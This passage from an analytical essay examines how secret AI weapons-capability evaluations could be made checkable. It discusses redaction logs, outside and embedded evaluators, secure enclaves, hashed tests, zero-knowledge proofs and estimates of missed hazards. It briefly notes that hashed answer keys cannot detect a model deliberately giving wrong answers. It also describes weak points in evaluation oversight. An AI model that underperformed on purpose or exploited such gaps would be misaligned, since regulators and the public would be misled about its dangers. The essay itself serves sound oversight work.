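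Short versions of such a log already exist for company secrets. After METR reviewed GPT-5, METR employee Lucas Sato listed the redactions in three lines: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none had affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Statements like these take a few minutes to write, and agencies that test models could adopt them immediately.

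### How far public text takes a reviewer

Outsiders can evaluate a safety case without special access, as they did for Claude Mythos 5.1. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's higher chemical and biological threshold, the ability to replace scarce experts. Outside reviewers who relied on the public evidence agreed that this was probably right, but found several weaknesses in Anthropic's case for it.

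The verdict depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten in all and only three for chemical weapons. Anthropic appeared not to have added a new automated test for this threshold since May. Outside groups had examined a near-final version of the model for some other risks, but Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings.

The reviewers' most specific complaint was about a test in which the model and human participants analysed and designed RNA sequences. The humans had up to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, and an allowance of one million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which cost about $50. At the wages Anthropic pays such scientists, one person's time would have cost several hundred dollars. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's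 resources. If the model did worse because its budget was too small, the test was less able to detect the model's abilities than it appeared.

The reviewers could identify this possible flaw from the public text, but they could not tell whether it had occurred or how large it was. To find out, they would have needed Anthropic to run the test again with a larger budget or publish how the score changed as the budget grew. They recommended that an outside assessor receive all the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

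They got that far because Anthropic had published the time limits, hardware and token allowance, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. Including the same details in a summary of a model's nuclear evaluation would be just as harmless.

### Reviewers who can see more

In an October 2026 plan for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposed that outside assessors check the government's secret cyber tests. She objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside can catch its errors. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government. Her examples are centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and the terms of their government sponsorship restrict outside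 work, so they would not depend on money from AI developers.

Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, divides the work in the same way, with outside assessors testing a service and officials deciding whether to authorise it. Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and money. The time could be a problem because the assessors would have to do their work within the 30-day access period.

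The plan would probably catch technical mistakes, but these centres, though independent of the developers, are not independent of the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre for communications and computing, so that centre would be an awkward judge of the NSA's work. The agency could also ignore an assessor's advice without anyone knowing. It could reduce that problem by publishing each year how many times it had overruled an assessor.

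The three nuclear weapons laboratories are also federally funded centres, and the NNSA sponsors them. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapons work, and they could do the same for AI tests. A fully independent reviewer would be better than a rival laboratory, but there may be none with the right knowledge of warhead design.

AI companies have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. They use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions. OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each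 group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The first large test of these rules at Anthropic was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

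In this case readers learn how much was withheld but cannot see the withheld material. That is still far more than the public knows about the NNSA's tests of Claude. METR had no weapons secrets to protect, but an agency that says it cannot publish even a list of what it withheld should have to explain why it can't when METR could.

However, access to a company does not include access to the government's secrets. An evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic could see only the little that the NNSA told the company about its tests. Only the government can grant clearances and decide who has a need to know. The evaluators' expertise is also mostly in AI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for expertise in assessing frontier models, which need not include knowledge of how weapons programmes fail.

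Money can also make evaluators dependent. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A reviewer with access can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR can work with several companies, while a cleared weapons scientist may have only one possible employer, which can also take away the clearance.

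Legislators are less dependent on the agencies because they control the agencies' budgets. Members of Congress do not need clearances to receive secret briefings, although their staff do. A committee can also commission experts, as the House Armed Services Committee did with the Drell panel. Few members could judge whether 40 tasks on warhead design were the right ones. They can more easily check that the annex exists, that the signers were independent, and that officials reviewed each restriction on time.

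| Reviewer | Access to classified evidence | Who can restrict what it publishes | What it can best confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centre | Yes, if the agency agrees that it needs to know | The government | The tasks and grades were right |
| Evaluators inside an AI company | None through the company | The company, by redaction, and at OpenAI also by asking for a delay | The testers used the right model and got its best performance |
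| Congressional committee | Yes, in briefings | Classification rules | Officials followed the procedure |
| Outside readers | None | Nobody | The public reasoning is sound |

No single reviewer can confirm everything, so the nuclear safety case should have at least two attestations. A scientist from another weapons laboratory could vouch for the tasks and the grading. An evaluator such as METR could confirm that the model the NNSA received was the one the developer later released, and that the developer had not weakened it before handing it over.

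### How the argument can go wrong

Even with honest people at every stage, the public claim can end up broader than the evidence. A tester may examine the secret step for only one type of weapon and note this in the annex. The official who writes the summary may leave out the type of weapon, perhaps because it is classified, and the developer's press office may then announce that the model "poses no nuclear risk". Readers would not know that the evidence covers only one type of weapon. Similarly, the reviewers' verdict on the Skipjack cipher did not cover the flawed system for police access. DeepMind's safety case was limited to "internal deployment" but did not define the term, which, as Barrett and colleagues pointed out, could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The people who sign the attestation should approve the exact wording of the public claim,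 including any version in a press release.

Evidence also goes out of date when the developer improves the model. In the earlier example, a clean result with a sensitive test left a 1.2 per cent chance that the model had the capability. If there is an 8 per cent chance that the next version has gained it, the total is

0.012 + 0.988 × 0.08 ≈ 9.1 per cent

which is almost back to the original 10. Barrett and colleagues raise a related worry about DeepMind's practice of assuming that, if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will too. Developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities on which such safety cases depend. The reviewers want each safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

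With a secret hazard, the threat can change as well as the model. Intelligence officers might learn that a group has solved the problem that used to hold it back, so that a little help from a model now matters a great deal. They could not publish their reason for withdrawing a claim in the safety case, and the group might infer from even a sudden, unexplained withdrawal that someone was watching. If every claim expired after six months unless the agency renewed it, a lapse would reveal less, because it might be due only to a backlog.

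Readers can easily mistake an empty entry in a list of hazards for evidence that there is no hazard. When a system card has no nuclear section, as with Anthropic's in September, a reader cannot tell whether nobody tested for nuclear risk, someone tested and found nothing, or someone found something and could not report it. Developers should therefore mark every entry as "not examined", "examined, no serious help found", or "examined, result withheld".

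Officials would have to use the last of these consistently, either withholding every result in a sensitive field or publishing every one. If they published clean results and withheld only alarming ones, readers could infer from the word "withheld" that the model was dangerous. If they withhold every result, the developer cannot count the entry as evidence of safety, and a reader who began with a 10 per cent estimate should not change it.

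## Can cryptography or secure hardware make a secret test checkable?

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust that the person who signed it is honest. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of that trust with evidence outsiders can check, such as a chip's digital signature or a mathematical proof. They could also let testers ask more sensitive questions, because testers would no longer have to rely on a developer's promise not to record the questions.

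### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is isolated computer hardware that runs only agreed code and can prove which code it ran. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. It also calculates and signs a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Users check the signed hash before they send the enclave anything secret.

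In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried out a secure enclave for AI testing with UK AISI and Anthropic. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the two sides first made mock versions of the model and the questions, which a researcher could use to write the test code. Both sides then read and approved the code, checked the enclave's signature, and sent in the model and the questions over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the code, gave the results only to the researcher, and shut down.

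The trial protected no real secrets, since the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the test used five rows from a public set of biology questions. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the run took under two hours. OpenMined reports that the whole process took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results.

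The enclave's certificate proves that the approved code ran on a genuine chip, provided the chip's secrets have not leaked and the manufacturer and cloud company have not conspired. It does not prove that the developer supplied the same model it sells. Beers and Toner list a check for swapped models as a possible future feature.

Two tests with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested one of Google's smaller commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial had not done this. One test used questions from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The other used questions from the industry group MLCommons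 on subjects such as weapons and cyber attacks. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran the MLCommons test, and its staff judged the answers.

AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which each side can hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google's code for running Gemini contained proprietary functions that did not fit this scheme, and AVERI accepted the test anyway. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the certificate.

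The test ran on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. The chips would have to exchange data over encrypted links, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of this traffic could reveal information about the model. Speed is less of a problem, since an enclave slows the computation by less than 5 per cent. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. NIST is working with OpenMined on such evaluations and expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

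A nuclear laboratory also could not normally process Restricted Data questions in a commercial cloud, because the cloud is not normally approved for them and encrypting a question does not declassify it. The laboratory could instead put the enclave in its own classified facility. The hardware would then mainly protect the developer's weights from the government, which might persuade companies that are reluctant to hand over a copy. But code that both sides approve in advance is better suited to measuring known hazards than to letting a weapons designer hold an open-ended conversation with the model.

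### Fixing a test in advance

A hash can also show that nobody changed a test after seeing the results. The agency puts its tasks, marking scheme and pass mark in one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash before testing begins. Afterwards, a cleared reviewer hashes the file again. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed.

The random number prevents guessing. If the agency hashed only a pass mark between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

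Publishing a hash of the NSA's secret cyber threshold would partly answer the complaint that the agency could treat companies differently under it. If the agency had published one in August, a judge or congressional investigator with access could later check whether officials had used the same threshold for every company. The agency would also have to account for every hash it published, because otherwise it could prepare ten tests and later mention only the one with the most convenient result.

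A developer can publish a hash of its model's weights in the same way, so a laboratory can confirm it tested the version that went on sale. But even a trivial update would change the hash, and someone would have to decide whether the old result still applied.

### Hashed answer keys

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test of dangerous knowledge with readable questions and hashed answers. Experts write questions and hash their own answers. They then answer one another's questions without seeing the original answers. An auditor, who never needs to see the answers, keeps only the questions on which enough experts' hashes agree. Anyone can then put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

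A match proves that the model produced the experts' exact answer. Even a small difference in spelling gives a different hash, so the method works for the standard name of a chemical but not for a plan or an explanation. Bricman points out that the method also can't reveal whether a model deliberately gave a wrong answer.

Attackers can also try to guess the answers. To slow them down, Bricman suggests a hash that takes one processor core about a minute to calculate. Trying a list of 100,000 chemicals would take 69 days on one core, but only 100 minutes on 1,000 cores. An attacker whose AI model could narrow the list to 100 likely answers would need 100 minutes on a single core, so the method protects an answer least when models are already close to finding it.

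Publishing a hash of the test seems a poor choice for nuclear secrets. The questions might reveal which step worries the government, and the hash would let anyone confirm a correct guess. People with clearances are told not to confirm such guesses.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and warheads

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak applied the idea to arms control, where inspectors want to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead but must not learn its design.

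Under the protocol, the inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both and counting those that reach detectors on the other side. These counts would reveal the design, so the host country secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a real warhead lets about 300 neutrons through at one position, the host loads that detector with 700, and the final count is about 1,000. The host chooses the starting counts so that every position ends at about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the shape inside.

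If a fake let 450 neutrons through at that position, the count would be about 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so the inspectors would notice.

A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit the fake, so the host must prepare two supposedly identical sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which object. A cheat has an even chance of escaping detection once, but less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping it ten times in a row. Researchers demonstrated the physics in 2016 with patterns of metal cubes.

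The protocol proves that the two objects match. A match is worthless if the reference is itself a dummy, so the inspectors need a reference they have good reason to trust, such as a warhead from a randomly chosen missile on active duty. The test set has a similar role in an AI evaluation, and somebody has to establish separately that it is good.

### Proving what an AI model did

To prove that an AI computation was done correctly, the prover commits to the model's weights with a short fingerprint, much like a hash, and then writes the model's calculations as equations that must all hold if the output is genuine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one of the main techniques, the sumcheck protocol, which checks a huge sum through a short series of random challenges. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a prover who cheats is almost certain to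 fail one of them. Unlike an enclave, this method does not require trusting a chip manufacturer.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with secret weights had reached a stated score on public questions. A classified test would have to hide the questions as well. Whoever produced the proof would normally need both the weights and the questions. A nuclear laboratory would have both if it held the model on its own classified computers.

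The laboratory could publish cryptographic fingerprints of the model and the test, then prove that this model had solved fewer than five of the 40 tasks. People without clearances could check the score without trusting the laboratory's arithmetic. But a fixed program would have to do the grading, so a weapons scientist could not judge long answers. No laboratory is publicly known to have done this.

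The main obstacle has been the amount of computation required. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. Two systems from this autumn, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, make that look too pessimistic. Solberg (2026) presents Sable in *Sable* and compares it with FlashProve. The table compares both with zkLLM, an earlier system. The three ran on different chips and prove somewhat different things, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

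| System | Model | Proving speed on one chip | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used for each token | About 111 tokens a second, in passages of 1,024 tokens | Yes |

Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. That would be a heavy burden for a chatbot with millions of users, but a safety test needs much less computation. If a model attempted each of 40 tasks ten times, using 4,096 tokens per attempt, Sable could prove all 400 attempts in about ten hours on one chip. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, this would cost about $26. Long tests in which the model uses tools are harder to prove. At the same speed, proving an attempt of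 a million tokens would take more than six hours, and the proof would not cover what happened inside a search engine or another program.

Larger models also take longer to prepare. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that committing to a model's weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half, though the developer would have to do it only once per version. Proving took only 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times the size.

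Neither new system is ready for a secret test. Sable's proofs leak information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that the model rates most likely to come next in a passage. Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. On a standard text, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. A proof about the whole-number version is weak evidence about the model a developer sells, unless the developer sells that version.

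Faster methods check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only selected paths through the network. A full zkLLM proof for the same model took 388 seconds. But the faster proof includes the model's weights along each opened path, so a developer might not want to give it to outsiders.

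### Estimating how many hazards are missing

These methods can show that a laboratory ran an agreed test faithfully, but not that it was the right test. If the test left out the most dangerous kind of help a model could give, the enclave's signature would still be genuine, the hashes would match and the proof would be valid.

A statistical method can roughly estimate how many hazards a search has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two teams that look for hazards separately can make the same kind of estimate by counting the hazards that appear on both their lists.

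Suppose a cleared team lists 20 hazards, an uncleared team lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. The cleared team has found 12 of the other team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it found 40 per cent of all hazards, its 20 imply a total of

20 × 30 / 12 = 50

Together the teams have found 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 hazards, so about 12 are missing. The teams can publish this estimate without naming any hazard.

The calculation depends mainly on the cleared team finding secret and public hazards equally well. Suppose 16 of the 20 hazards it found are public and four are secret, and the uncleared team can find only public ones. The estimated number of public hazards is then 16 × 30 / 12 = 40. Estimating the number of secret hazards requires knowing what share of them the cleared team found, which can't be calculated from the counts.

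| Share of secret hazards the cleared team found | Secret hazards in total | All hazards | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 45 | 7 |
| 40% | 10 | 50 | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 60 | 22 |
| 10% | 40 | 80 | 42 |

A low share is plausible if the need-to-know rule has kept the team from seeing another agency's files. A second cleared team, from a different laboratory, would allow a separate estimate for the secret hazards. But if both teams had the same training and read the same intelligence, they would tend to find and miss the same hazards, so their findings would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

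The two original teams could have this problem too, since obvious hazards are likely to appear on both lists. They also have to agree on what counts as one hazard. If a stricter reader found only ten matches, the estimate would rise to 60, and with 15 matches it would fall to 40. Even if every assumption held, chance would leave a 95 per cent range of roughly 38 to 61. The estimate also does not measure how serious the missing hazards are.

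The teams could count the matches using private set intersection. Each team scrambles its list with a secret key and sends it to the other team. The other team scrambles it again with its own key, shuffles it and returns it. The order of the two scramblings makes no difference, so a hazard on both lists produces the same final code. The teams can count the matching codes without learning which hazards they represent.

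But an uncleared team could cheat by running the comparison twice and replacing one hazard on its list in between. If the count fell from 12 to 11, the team would know that the hazard it had replaced was on the secret list. Bricman describes the same attack on hashed answer keys. The teams could prevent it by publishing hashes of their lists first and allowing only one comparison.

The software also detects a match only if both teams describe the hazard in exactly the same way, which teams working separately would rarely do. A shared catalogue of hazards could not openly include the secret ones. A cleared referee who reads both lists and releases only the three counts would probably work better, although outsiders would then have to trust the referee.
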